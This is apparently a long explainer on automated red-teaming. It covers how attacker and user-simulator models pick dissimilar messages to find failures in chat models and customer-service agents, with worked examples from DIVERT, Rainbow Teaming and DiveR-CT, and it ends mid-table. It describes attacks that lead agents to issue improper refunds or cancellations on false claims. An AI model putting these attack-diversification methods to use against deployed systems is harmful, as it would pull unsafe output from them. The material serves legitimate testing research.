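# Selecting dissimilar user messages in automated red-teaming: how divergence between turns and conversations is measured and enforced

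## What does it mean to select test messages for variety?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its faults before others do. For AI, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes it as a structured exploration of a new system's risks, by people or by other AI. In automated red-teaming, language models do most of the human testers' work. One model, the user simulator, writes messages that a customer or a wrongdoer might send, and the model or agent under test, the target, answers them. Researchers call the simulator an attacker when it is used to elicit harmful output. At the end, a judge (usually another language model) or an ordinary program decides whether the target failed, and the process repeats.

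In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an attacker tries to get a chat model to produce something unsafe, and a moderation model scores the reply. Customer service needs a different check. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the simulator reads a short description of a customer and what the customer wants, then talks to a target that can look things up and make changes in a shop's or airline's database. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced. This check is quick and objective, but people often disagree with its verdict. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people took the simulator's place on 165 of these tasks. Of the conversations that the program marked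 as failures, they rated 70.6% as successes.

Testing of this kind is now routine. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which an "auditor" model invents scenarios, plays the user and fakes the results of the target's tool calls, and a judge scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 on. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained with as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs.

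Testers repeat runs because both sides of the conversation vary from run to run. A target built on GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single try, but its chance of solving the same task in all of eight tries was only about 25%. Yao and colleagues call the second measure pass^k, the chance that all *k* tries succeed, averaged over tasks. Red-teamers care about its complement, the chance that the target fails at least once in *k* tries. The equivalent for harmful requests is the attack success rate (ASR@k), the share of test goals for which at least one of *k* attempts elicits the unwanted behaviour.

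### A conversation with a fork in it

Suppose a simulator plays a customer who wants a refund for a kettle. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, and after that only if the item is faulty.

She asks to return the kettle and gives her order number. The target looks up the order, sees that the kettle arrived 41 days ago, and asks whether anything is wrong with it. She replies that it works, but she just never uses it. The target explains the rule and declines the refund. She says thanks anyway, and the conversation ends.

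Each of these five messages is a turn. Together with the database lookup, they form a trajectory, which is also a rollout because it starts from the first turn. The target behaved as it should have.

Another rollout would probably go through the same request, order number and lookup. A tester can avoid repeating them by reopening the stored conversation at the third turn, where the customer's answer matters most. This turn is called the junction. The two turns before it are the prefix, and everything from the junction on is the suffix. The simulator then writes several possible replacements, called candidates, for the customer's original message. In one, she says the kettle is fine but she doesn't use it. In another, she says somebody promised her a refund by phone last week. In a third, she says the courier lost the parcel for a fortnight, so she has had it for only 27 days. All the candidates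 have the same intent, which is to get the money back.

The system picks one candidate, restores the target and the database to their state just before the third turn, and continues the conversation from there. The new continuation is called a branch. If the system picks the courier story, and the target accepts it and issues a refund, the final database will contain a refund that should not be there. The tester has then found a failure that the original rollout showed no sign of. Most of this vocabulary comes from *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026), which presents DIVERT, a system that works this way. Petri's auditor can similarly roll a conversation back and try another path.

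In the example, selecting for variety means preferring the candidate message least like what the customer said before. The reason for this preference is what simulators produce when nobody intervenes.

### Why repeated runs look alike

Some of the sameness is deliberate. Yao and colleagues revised each customer description until it allowed only one correct outcome, so that a program could check the outcome. Two runs of the same task differ only in the random sampling of words on both sides of the conversation.

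Sampling produces variation, but it favours messages to which the model gives high probability. If the target fails only when the customer tells the courier story, and the simulator produces that story once in 500 runs, a tester would need about 350 full rollouts for an even chance of seeing it. Nakash and colleagues give this as one reason for not just running more rollouts, because ordinary simulators stick to high-probability, cooperative behaviour and failures that depend on a rare reply stay hidden. They call the tendency to cooperate "benevolence bias".

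There is good evidence that simulated users behave differently from people. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with human participants on the same tasks and with the same target. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its turns were polite, against 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% were short, against 29.0%. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at once, where a person might say only that they need help with a return. The target succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulator. Telling the simulator to act more like a person may not fix this. In a small trial on 50 tasks, a prompt based on these findings moved some habits closer to human ones but made the overall match worse.

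Simulated users can make a target look better or worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran retail tasks from τ-bench with people in four countries and found that simulated users overstated the target's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Simulated users also brought out different failures than people did, and swapping one simulator model for another changed the target's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Standard quality checks can miss a skewed simulator. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that four suites of such checks all missed a simulated user who gave kinder feedback to one chosen agent, even though this changed the agents' scores and ranks.

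Being cooperative and being repetitive are separate faults in a simulator, since it could be rude in the same way every time. Choosing dissimilar messages reduces repetition, but it makes the simulated user less accommodating only if some of the candidate messages are less accommodating.

Attackers have a further reason to repeat themselves, and it comes from training. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which means letting the model try things and making whatever earns a reward more likely. If success is the only thing that earns a reward, the hundredth use of a trick pays as well as the first. The arithmetic in Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, makes this easy to see. The attacker writes 16 messages for the same harmful goal, and each gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. Training then pushes the probability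 of each message up or down according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the 16 and $\sigma_r$ their standard deviation. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero.) Say 4 of the 16 succeed. The average is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The four successes might be four different ideas or one idea written out four times, and the numbers would be identical. A trick that the attacker stumbles on early becomes more common, turns up more often in the next batch, and earns more reward there.

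Beutel and colleagues describe the end state as an attacker that repeats nearly the same successful attack. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, even without training, a search that ranks attacks by a single harmfulness score can keep selecting one family of attack.

One possible remedy is to train the attacker against defenders that learn to resist it. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red this way and argues that stronger defenders force the attacker to find more diverse attacks. That may hold at OpenAI's scale, but in a smaller experiment by Tava, the attacker's messages grew more alike even though it also trained against a learning defender.

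### Putting a number on difference

To choose the least similar candidate, a program needs a number for similarity. The usual approach starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate model computes it, in such a way that texts of similar meaning get lists that lie close together. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers. With only two, each message is an arrow on a sheet of paper, and the program can compare two messages by the angle between their arrows. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle:

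$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

For the kettle example, we can invent embeddings of (4, 3) for the customer's original message, (3, 4) for the "gathering dust" candidate, (0, 5) for the promised refund and (−3, 4) for the courier story. Each arrow has length 5, so the bottom of the fraction is always 25.

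- Gathering dust: (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 24/25 = 0.96, a distance of 0.04.
- Promised refund: (4×0 + 3×5) / 25 = 15/25 = 0.60, a distance of 0.40.
- Courier story: (4×(−3) + 3×4) / 25 = 0/25 = 0, a distance of 1.

A system that selects for variety would pick the courier story. Real messages about the same errand usually score much closer to one another than these do. The length of an arrow doesn't affect the score. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the score stays at 0.96.

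In this example, the program compares each candidate with a single earlier message, but it could use many, such as everything the simulator has tried so far. The texts it compares a candidate with are the reference set. If the set holds more than one text, someone has to decide whether to use the candidate's average similarity to all of them or only its similarity to the closest match.

### Where variety can enter

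Choosing among candidates is the least invasive method because it leaves the simulator unchanged. The simulator writes a few messages, and the program scores them and sends one to the target. DIVERT does this at each junction with three candidates. Selection cannot add variety that the candidates lack, so if all three say that the kettle is gathering dust, the selected message will too.

Developers can also train the simulator to prefer variety by rewarding difference. Beutel and colleagues had their attacker make a series of attempts and rewarded it both for succeeding and for departing from its own earlier attempts. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a reward for low average similarity to a fixed set of reference attacks. An attacker trained this way should produce varied messages without selection afterwards, but the training is more delicate, and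 in some configurations the added reward made it collapse.

An archive instead sorts messages by kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of ten categories of risk by ten styles of attack, with room for one message in each of the 100 slots. A new message competes only with the current occupant of its own slot, so a brilliant role-play attack can't replace a mediocre one that relies on misspellings. The designers decide what counts as different when they draw the grid, so a kind of message they did not think of has no slot. A full grid can also overstate how varied the messages are. *T-MAP* (2026), which applies an archive to agents that use tools, cautions that coverage of the grid is not a definitive measure of diversity, and measures the variety of wording, meaning and actions separately.

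These approaches can be combined. Rainbow Teaming, for example, also discards any new message worded too similarly to the one it came from.

### The choice comes early and the failure comes late

Selecting a candidate by cosine similarity takes little compute because it happens before the target has replied. For the same reason, the chosen message may not lead to the behavior the tester is looking for. The score compares only two customer messages, and the target may not show that behavior until several turns later.

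Some failures appear only in later turns. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, ran automated five-turn conversations against six models and found them on average 71% more vulnerable, in English, after the fifth turn than after the first. Their count is cumulative, so a conversation that fails at the second turn still counts as failed at the fifth, and the failure rate can't fall between turns. The increase therefore doesn't prove that models weaken as a conversation goes on, but a tester who stopped after the first reply would have missed a large share of the failures.

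In the kettle conversation, the score could mislead in either direction. The courier story is as far as possible from the original message, yet the target might check the delivery record, repeat the 30-day rule and decline, and the conversation would end the same way. If the customer had instead answered, almost as she did originally, that the kettle works *most of the time*, an embedding would probably put her answer very close to the original. But that answer suggests a fault, and because faulty items fall under a different rule, everything after that turn could change.

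Red-teaming can aim for two kinds of variety. Local diversity is the difference between candidate messages at one turn, regardless of what follows. Trajectory diversity is the difference between whole conversations, or between their suffixes. Picking the least similar next message guarantees some local diversity, but it produces trajectory diversity only if targets tend to respond differently to different messages, which has to be measured.

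## How does a system choose the message least like the original?

DIVERT begins by running each task normally one or more times and putting the resulting conversations in a pool. It then picks a conversation from the pool and branches from it, as in the kettle example. The finished branch also goes into the pool, so a later round can branch from it again. Nakash and colleagues, who built DIVERT at IBM Research, have the program take conversations in rotation because concentrating on those that failed would bias the test towards failures it had already found.

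### Restoring the conversation

A branch shows what a different message does only if everything before that message stays the same. The branch has to start with the same conversation text and the same database contents, including any change the target has already made, such as a new delivery address. Resending the customer's earlier messages wouldn't guarantee this, because the target might answer them differently.

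DIVERT therefore saves a snapshot just before each user turn. The snapshot holds the conversation so far, the tool calls and their results, the database, the internal state of both the target and the simulator, and the random seed. To run a branch, the program loads the snapshot and inserts the new message.

Exact copies may also save computation. A server running a language model can often reuse its work on the opening of a conversation if a new conversation starts with exactly the same tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A single changed word breaks the match, and Nakash and colleagues found that identical openings made up only 0.5–0.6% of the tokens in ordinary rollouts. With branches, the share was 35% in the airline tasks, 43% in retail and 58% in telecom. They did not measure how much time or money this would save on a real server.

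### Picking the junction

A language model reads the whole conversation, including the tool calls, and picks the junction, which is the user turn where a different message would most change the target's behaviour without changing what the customer wants. It also gives a reason for its choice, which the program passes to the model that writes the candidate messages.

In one of the airline conversations, a customer wants to cancel a booking, but the target has no proof that the customer is insured. At first, the target follows the policy and escalates the case instead of cancelling. The junction is the turn where the proof is missing. In the branch, the customer supplies an insurance confirmation number, and the target cancels the booking even though the airline's records show no insurance.

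The model predicts which turn will make the best junction, and DIVERT doesn't try the other turns to see whether branching there would have changed more. Because the model runs at a temperature of 0.7, two attempts on the same conversation can choose different turns. (At a temperature of 0, a model always takes its most probable next word, and at higher temperatures it departs from that word more readily.) This adds some variety before any program compares messages. Nakash and colleagues write that the model's choices change the target's behaviour more than branching at a fixed position would, but their ablation compares the junction chooser only with full rollouts.

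### Three candidates and one winner

At the junction, a language model writes *K* = 3 candidates from the same prompt, again at temperature 0.7. The prompt instructs it to keep the customer's intent but challenge the target in a new way. The model writes each candidate without the others in its context, so any differences among them come from random sampling.

The program then embeds the candidates and the original message with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model small enough to run on a laptop. It keeps the candidate with the lowest cosine similarity to the original message:

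$$u^* = \arg\min_{u_k} \; \cos\big(\phi(u_k), \phi(u)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the original message, $u_1$ to $u_K$ are the candidates, and $\phi$ turns a message into its embedding. This step doesn't test whether the selected message makes sense or still serves the customer's goal. Nakash and colleagues checked intent only afterwards, using a language model as judge.

The conversation then continues until the customer's task is complete, or until it reaches 100 turns or 10 errors. The target runs at temperature 0 and the simulator at 0.7, so most of the remaining randomness comes from the simulated customer.

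### How different is the winner?

To check that the selection step has an effect, Nakash and colleagues measured how similar 4,500 candidates, 1,500 from each of the three domains, were to the original message. The least similar candidate at a junction had a mean similarity of 0.711, the middle one 0.769 and the most similar one 0.817. The order was the same in every domain.

Sorting the candidates by similarity before averaging guaranteed this order, so even three rewordings of a single sentence would produce it. Only the size of the gap is informative.

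The 0.106 gap between the least and most similar candidates overstates the effect of selection, because a tester who skipped that step would get a random candidate, not always the most similar one. A random candidate has a mean similarity of about 0.766, and selection lowers that to 0.711. In cosine distance, a random candidate is 0.234 from the original message and the selected one is 0.289. About four-fifths of the selected candidate's distance comes from having a model write a new message, and one-fifth from choosing the least similar of three.

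Nakash and colleagues do not report how an ordinary simulator scores when it answers the same turn again. If its answers also averaged about 0.77, the instruction to challenge the target in a new way would have no detectable effect on this score.

### What would more candidates buy?

DIVERT could generate more than three candidates. The following estimate of the benefit is a rough calculation from the published figures, and nobody has run the experiment.

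Assume that the similarities at a junction follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The highest and lowest of three draws from a normal distribution are on average 1.69 standard deviations apart. Since the measured gap is 0.106, the standard deviation is about 0.106 / 1.69 = 0.063. The lowest of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so with ten candidates the winner's expected similarity would be

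$$0.766 - 1.54 \times 0.063 \approx 0.67.$$

Extra candidates also use tokens. Each one takes 108.68 on average, and picking the junction takes 103.48. But a branch uses fewer tokens than a full rollout because it skips the prefix. An average airline rollout uses 5,763.52 tokens. A branch saves 795.90 tokens for the target and 563.56 for the simulator and the rest of the testing system, or 1,359.46 in total. With three candidates, the overhead is 429.52 tokens, which leaves a net saving of 929.94, about 16% of a full rollout.

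| Candidates (*K*) | Expected similarity of the winner | Overhead per branch (tokens) | Net saving per branch (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.766 | 212 | 1,147 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 430 | 930 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 647 | 713 |
| 10 | 0.669 | 1,190 | 169 |
| 11 | 0.666 | 1,299 | 61 |
| 12 | 0.664 | 1,408 | −48 |

For three candidates, the estimate of 0.713 is close to the measured 0.711. Going from three to ten would lower the chosen message's similarity to the original by about 0.04 and remove most of the token saving. With more than 11 candidates, a branch would use more tokens than a full rollout. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020), which reviews an older method of choosing dissimilar software test inputs, reports that experiments found no significant improvement beyond ten candidates. Those inputs were not customer messages, so the agreement between the two limits may be a coincidence.

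The limit of 11 candidates may matter little to a tester who pays by the token. Nakash and colleagues list a price of $0.19 per million output tokens for the model that writes the candidates, and $10 or more for a leading commercial target. At those prices, the money that one branch saves on target tokens would pay for more than 380 candidates. That figure is too high, because the published token counts seem to leave out the text that the model reads. A candidate's 108.68 tokens can hardly include its prompt, which contains the transcript. Even so, a tester with an expensive target could afford more than 11 candidates.

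The best reason to generate more candidates may be that rare ideas become more likely to appear, which the bell curve also doesn't show. If the model produces the courier story in 5% of its attempts, a set of three candidates will contain it 14% of the time, and a set of ten 40% of the time. A larger set won't help if the model never produces the story. It also gives the program more chances to pick something strange, since the strangest message often has the lowest similarity.

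### The second branch can repeat the first

DIVERT compares each candidate only with the message it would replace. This is enough for a single branch, but suppose the tester wants a second branch from the same turn of the kettle conversation.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we give the messages new invented embeddings and describe each by the angle of its arrow. The customer's original message is at 0°, and the courier story used in the first branch is at 70°. The new candidates are a reworded courier story (68°), a remark that the kettle is still in its box (30°), and the promised refund (−60°).

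| Candidate | Cosine distance from the original message | Cosine distance from the nearest earlier message |
|---|---|---|
| Courier story, reworded (68°) | 0.63 | 0.001 |
| Still in its box (30°) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Promised refund (−60°) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the program measures distance only from the original message, it selects the reworded courier story, and the second branch nearly duplicates the first. If the reference set also includes the first branch's message, and the program scores each candidate by its distance to the nearest member of the set, it selects the promised refund.

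How often this happens in DIVERT depends on its settings. With eight rollouts and four branches per task, taking conversations in rotation would normally start each branch from a different rollout, so the same stored message would not be used twice. But rollouts of the same task tend to be similar. If the customer says in all of them that she never uses the kettle, and the courier story is always the candidate least like that statement, she may tell the courier story in all four branches.

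Reopening a branch can also make the program repeat a conversation it already has. The courier story is now the original message, and the candidate least like it may be the customer's first message.

### Comparing a message with its parent

The filter in Rainbow Teaming, the system that sorts attacks into a grid, also compares each new message only with its parent, the message that the attacker rewrote to produce it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) specifies that the filter measures similarity with BLEU, a score based on the short word sequences that two texts share. The limit is 0.6, and Samvelyan and colleagues report that it removes about 24% of the rewrites.

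This filter is needed because the grid alone does not prevent copies. The grid's categories overlap, so one message can fit several slots. Without the filter, the search tended to reuse a highly effective message across the grid.

The filter only sets a minimum difference. It treats a rewrite that barely passes the same as one that shares no words with its parent, and which message keeps the slot then depends on harmfulness. This may suit an attacker that already has a goal, but it does little for a tester who wants messages as different as possible from what the simulator has said before.

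*Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) and *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later version that can store several messages in each slot, both kept the parent filter and its limit of 0.6. In all of these systems, the filter compares a rewrite only with its parent, so two rewrites of one parent can be identical to each other, and a rewrite of a rewrite can return to the wording of its grandparent.

Toh and colleagues give their attacker some memory by putting earlier messages in its prompt instead of using them in a similarity score. When the attacker writes a message for a slot, the prompt includes the last three successful messages from that slot, with a critique of each. After 1,000 rounds, the attack success rate was 0.65 with three remembered messages, 0.62 with two and 0.49 with four. It is hard to see why a fourth message would lower the rate so much, and the drop may be partly due to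 chance. Toh and colleagues also instruct the attacker to use the critiques to write something more harmful, so the memory is not purely for variety.

### Comparing it with every earlier test

Software testers have chosen dissimilar inputs for about two decades, using a method called adaptive random testing. In ordinary programs, the inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together. If an input passes, similar inputs will probably pass too, so the next test should use a dissimilar one.

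The usual procedure generates a fixed number of random candidates, often ten. For each candidate $c$, the program finds the closest test in the set $E$ of tests it has already run. It then runs the candidate whose closest match is farthest away:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \min_{e \in E} \; d(c, e)$$

Here $C$ is the set of candidates and $d$ is any measure of distance, such as cosine distance. This rule picked the promised refund. It gives a near copy of any earlier test a score close to zero, no matter how far the copy is from the other earlier tests.

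*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* also describes a version that works more like a parent filter. The program draws a circle around every earlier test and accepts the first candidate that falls outside all of them. The circles shrink as the number of tests grows, because otherwise they would eventually cover everything and no candidate could pass. Rainbow Teaming's limit of 0.6 can stay fixed because it applies only to the parent.

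*Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (2024) shows that comparing every candidate with every earlier test requires a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of tests. With three candidates per test, 1,000 tests would need about 1.5 million comparisons. For a program that runs in a microsecond, the comparisons can take longer than the tests themselves. A conversation between two language models takes far longer than a few thousand multiplications, so saving computing time is a poor reason to compare candidates with only one message.

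In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) applied the rule to 46 language model prompt templates for tasks such as arithmetic and text classification. For each task, they used the rule to decide the order in which to run a pool of inputs. They scored each order from 0 to 100, with higher scores when failing inputs appeared sooner. A random order scores about 50.

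The results depended on the distance measure. One measure uses an ordinary file compressor to compress two texts together and separately, because similar texts compress better together. With this measure, the rule improved the score by an average of 7.24% over random order. With cosine distance between sentence embeddings, which is closest to what DIVERT uses, the rule did not significantly beat random order across the 46 tasks. It did much better on a task that involved sorting descriptions into categories (66.6 against 50.1) and much worse on one about coloured objects (34.5 against 48.6). Improving the reference set can't fix a distance measure that misses the differences that matter to the target. The tests used single prompts from a fixed pool, so they don't show how the rule would perform in a conversation.

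### Averaging over the whole history

A program can also score a candidate by its average distance from everything in the reference set. *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026) describes maxi-sum, which picks the candidate with the largest total distance. Both methods always pick the same candidate, because each average is the total divided by the same number.

An average sounds more thorough than a single nearest match. With cosine similarity, however, it throws most of the history away. If every embedding has length 1, the average similarity between a candidate $a$ and $n$ earlier messages $e_1, \dots, e_n$ is

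$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a \cdot e_i = a \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\right).$$

The term in brackets is the mean of all the earlier vectors. The program is therefore again comparing each candidate with a single vector, which may not correspond to anything the customer said.

Suppose the customer has sent three slightly different messages saying she never uses the kettle, at −10°, 0° and 10°, and one telling the courier story, at 120°. The mean arrow points to about 19°. The program must choose between a reworded courier story at 118° and a new excuse at −70°. The reworded courier story is farther from the mean arrow, and its average distance from the earlier messages is 1.10, against 0.99 for the new excuse, so the program would choose it again. It would choose the new excuse if it measured distance to the nearest earlier message, which is 0.50 for the new excuse and 0.001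 for the courier story.

The same weakness does more harm when developers use the average as a training reward. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe "novelty stagnation" in curiosity-driven red teaming, an earlier method that rewards an attacker for a low average similarity to everything it has written before. As the history grows, each new message has less effect on the average, so the attacker can repeat an unusual message with almost no loss of reward.

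Say that the attacker has written $t$ messages and that its next one has an average similarity of 0.2 to them, which earns a good reward. If it then writes exactly the same message again, the history contains one perfect match, and the average rises to

$$\frac{0.2t + 1}{t + 1} = 0.2 + \frac{0.8}{t + 1}.$$

After 100 messages, repetition raises the average by about 0.008. The attacker wrote 512,000 messages in the main experiments, and by the end of such a run the rise would be less than 0.000002, far too small to discourage repetition.

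When a program only has to rank a few candidates, the size of the reward doesn't matter, because the program picks the least similar candidate however small the margin. It can still pick the same outlier again and again, as the courier story shows, but it doesn't lose its signal the way a training process does.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to average only over the *k* most similar earlier messages, with *k* = 16:

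$$B(x) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x' \in N_k(x)} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of the *k* earlier messages closest to $x$. Once the attacker has written 16 near copies of a message, the nearest neighbours of the next copy are all copies too, and its reward falls almost to the minimum of −1. The number of repetitions needed is the same whether the history holds a thousand messages or half a million.

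DiveR-CT also stops rewarding extra harm once the replies' average harmfulness reaches a set threshold. Beyond that point, the attacker can increase its reward only by writing more varied messages. If the average falls below the threshold, training automatically gives harmfulness more weight. In curiosity-driven red teaming, by contrast, a more harmful reply always increases the reward, so the attacker can make up for repetitive messages by drawing out more harmful replies.

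At an attack success rate of about 0.69, the mean cosine distance between successful attacks was 0.391 for DiveR-CT, compared with 0.363 for curiosity-driven red teaming. This difference reflects both changes. To isolate the effect of the choice of neighbours, Zhao and colleagues trained versions of DiveR-CT that used the entire history, 16 neighbours or one.

| Messages in the comparison | Mean cosine distance between attacks | Vendi score, by meaning | Vendi score, by wording |
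|---|---|---|---|
| Entire history | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.896 |
| 16 nearest | 0.391 | 0.123 | 0.964 |
| 1 nearest | 0.388 | 0.113 | 0.899 |

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct messages a set contains. The version that used the entire history had the largest mean distance, as expected, because its reward measured that distance. The version that used sixteen neighbours had the higher value on both Vendi scores, but on the score for meaning it led the entire-history version by only 0.006, with standard errors of about 0.01 from three training runs. The argument that the average fades is mathematically sound, but the evidence that replacing it makes a large difference is weaker.

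The results also call for caution because the attacker and the main target were both small models based on GPT-2, and each attack was a single message. Zhao and colleagues measured variety in meaning with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the same embedding model they had used in the reward, so if the attacker had learned to exploit that model's quirks, its messages would look more varied than they were.

### How many neighbours, and which ones?

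Using the 16 nearest neighbours makes sense for an attacker that writes hundreds of thousands of messages. A DIVERT-style test with four branches per task would have fewer than 16 messages to compare, so the nearest 16 would include all of them and the score would again be the plain average.

*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) describes a system for software agents that compares each proposed action with up to 64 of the agent's recent actions, averages the three highest similarities and picks the action with the lowest average. It uses only three because, according to the paper, unrelated older actions would otherwise hide a repetition.

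Even three neighbours can be too many to average over. In the example with messages at −10°, 0°, 10° and 120°, only one earlier message tells the courier story, so the three closest matches for the reworded version at 118° are one near copy and two messages about never using the kettle. Their average distance is 0.93, against 0.66 for the new excuse, so the system selects the courier story again. An average over *k* neighbours reliably detects a repetition only after the simulator has made it several times. For a handful of branches, using the single nearest match is safer, although one odd message in the reference set can then rule out everything close to it.

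The program also needs to compare messages that serve the same purpose. A customer's order number is very different from her reason for a return, but it isn't a new reason. The most useful reference set for a junction would contain the original message and the messages that earlier branches used at the same point. It could also include the customer's answers from other rollouts in which the target asked the same question. DIVERT already stores all of these conversations, so it would only need to change the comparison.

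Whether to keep messages that led to failures in the reference set depends on what the tester wants to learn. If they stay, the program moves away from them and looks for other problems. Yoon and colleagues tried leaving them out, so that the program avoided only inputs that the target had handled correctly in at least half of several attempts. With the compression measure, this revealed failures earlier in 32 of the 46 tasks, but the average improvement was only 0.96%.

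They argue that finding several similar failures can be useful, because one wrong answer from a language model rarely reveals its cause. In one of their tasks, the model twice mistook a description of a company for a description of a building, both times because the text mentioned locations. A developer who saw only one of these cases might have dismissed it as chance. Similarly, a tester in the kettle test could leave the successful courier story out of the reference set, so that the next branch could use a lost parcel, a wrong address or a neighbour who signed for the delivery. The tester would learn whether the target accepts any story about late delivery or just that one.

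## What does cosine similarity detect, and what does it miss?

Suppose the customer in the kettle conversation originally said, "The kettle works but I never use it." One candidate, "The kettle never works but I use it", has the same eight words in a different order. Another, "Nothing wrong with mine, just gathering dust", shares no words with the original. A tester would want the first candidate because it reports a fault, which could change the rest of the conversation, while the second gives the target no new information. But a program that picks the least similar candidate may well pick the second, depending on how it measures similarity.

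### Scoring the same messages three ways

The simplest measures count shared words. BLEU, the score behind Rainbow Teaming's parent filter, starts with the share of a message's words that also appear in a reference text. It does the same for sequences of two or more words (n-grams), combines the shares in a geometric mean, and lowers the score if the message is shorter than the reference. All eight words of the reordered message appear in the original, and so do four of its seven two-word sequences: "the kettle", "works but", "but I" and "use it". Counting only single words and pairs, its score is

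$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{8} \times \frac{4}{7}} \approx 0.76.$$

The dust message scores 0. (BLEU normally counts sequences of up to four words. The reordered message has no four-word sequence in common with the original, so the usual version would give it 0 too, unless it included a correction for short texts.)

Self-BLEU uses the same arithmetic, with the simulator's own earlier messages as the reference, so a high score means repetition. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, list it as one of the two usual definitions of variety for trained attackers, next to cosine distance. As a reward, it has a minus sign in front:

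$$B(x) = -\sum_{n=1}^{K} \text{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal{X}}(x, n)$$

Here $x$ is the new message, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of earlier ones, and $n$ the length of the word sequences, up to a maximum of $K$.

Normalized compression distance is the file-compressor measure with which Yoon and colleagues beat random order. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) defines it for sets of any size, and for two texts the formula becomes

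$$\text{NCD}(x, y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

where $C$ is the length after compression and $xy$ is the two texts joined together.

We can work this out by hand with a toy compressor that uses one unit for each new word and one unit for any stored sequence, however long. The original message takes 8 units. The reordered message also takes 8 on its own, but only 4 after the original, because it consists of four stored pieces ("the kettle", "never", "works but I" and "use it"). The distance is (12 − 8) / 8 = 0.5. The dust message takes 7 units both on its own and after the original, so its distance is (15 − 7) / 8 = 1. Real compressors work on characters and add some overhead, which makes the measure unreliable for messages this short.

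Cosine similarity depends on the embedding. With the crudest embedding, a list of word counts, the original and reordered messages have a similarity of 1 because their lists are identical, while the dust message has a similarity of 0 to the original.

| Candidate | BLEU (single words and pairs) | Compression distance (toy compressor) | Cosine similarity of word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle never works but I use it | 0.76 | 0.5 | 1 |
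| Nothing wrong with mine, just gathering dust | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The dust message is less similar on all three measures. Sentence embeddings should do better, because the models that compute them take word order into account and have learned from large amounts of text that "gathering dust" and "never use it" occur in similar contexts. The main reason to prefer embeddings to word counts is that they can discount rewording.

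Some systems combine the measures. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) penalises an attacker for both Self-BLEU and cosine similarity to its earlier successes. The two measures may overlap a good deal. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained three versions of one attacker to vary its messages, one using embedding distance, one Self-BLEU and one n-gram overlap. On 30 test goals, the average embedding distance between messages with the same goal was 0.259, 0.253 and 0.260 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. All three versions were also rewarded for using different named strategies, which may partly explain why the distances were so similar.

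Wang and colleagues object to both measures because neither guarantees variety in attack style or kind of harm. Song and colleagues tested a version of this objection directly.

### Topic outweighs approach

Song and colleagues took 50 harmful goals from AdvBench, a public list of 520, and a handful of strategies from each of two published lists, Déjà Vu and PAP. A language model wrote attacks that combined each goal with each strategy. They then computed the average cosine similarity between attacks that shared a goal, a strategy or both.

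| Strategy list | Embedding model | Same goal, same strategy | Same goal, different strategy | Different goal, same strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

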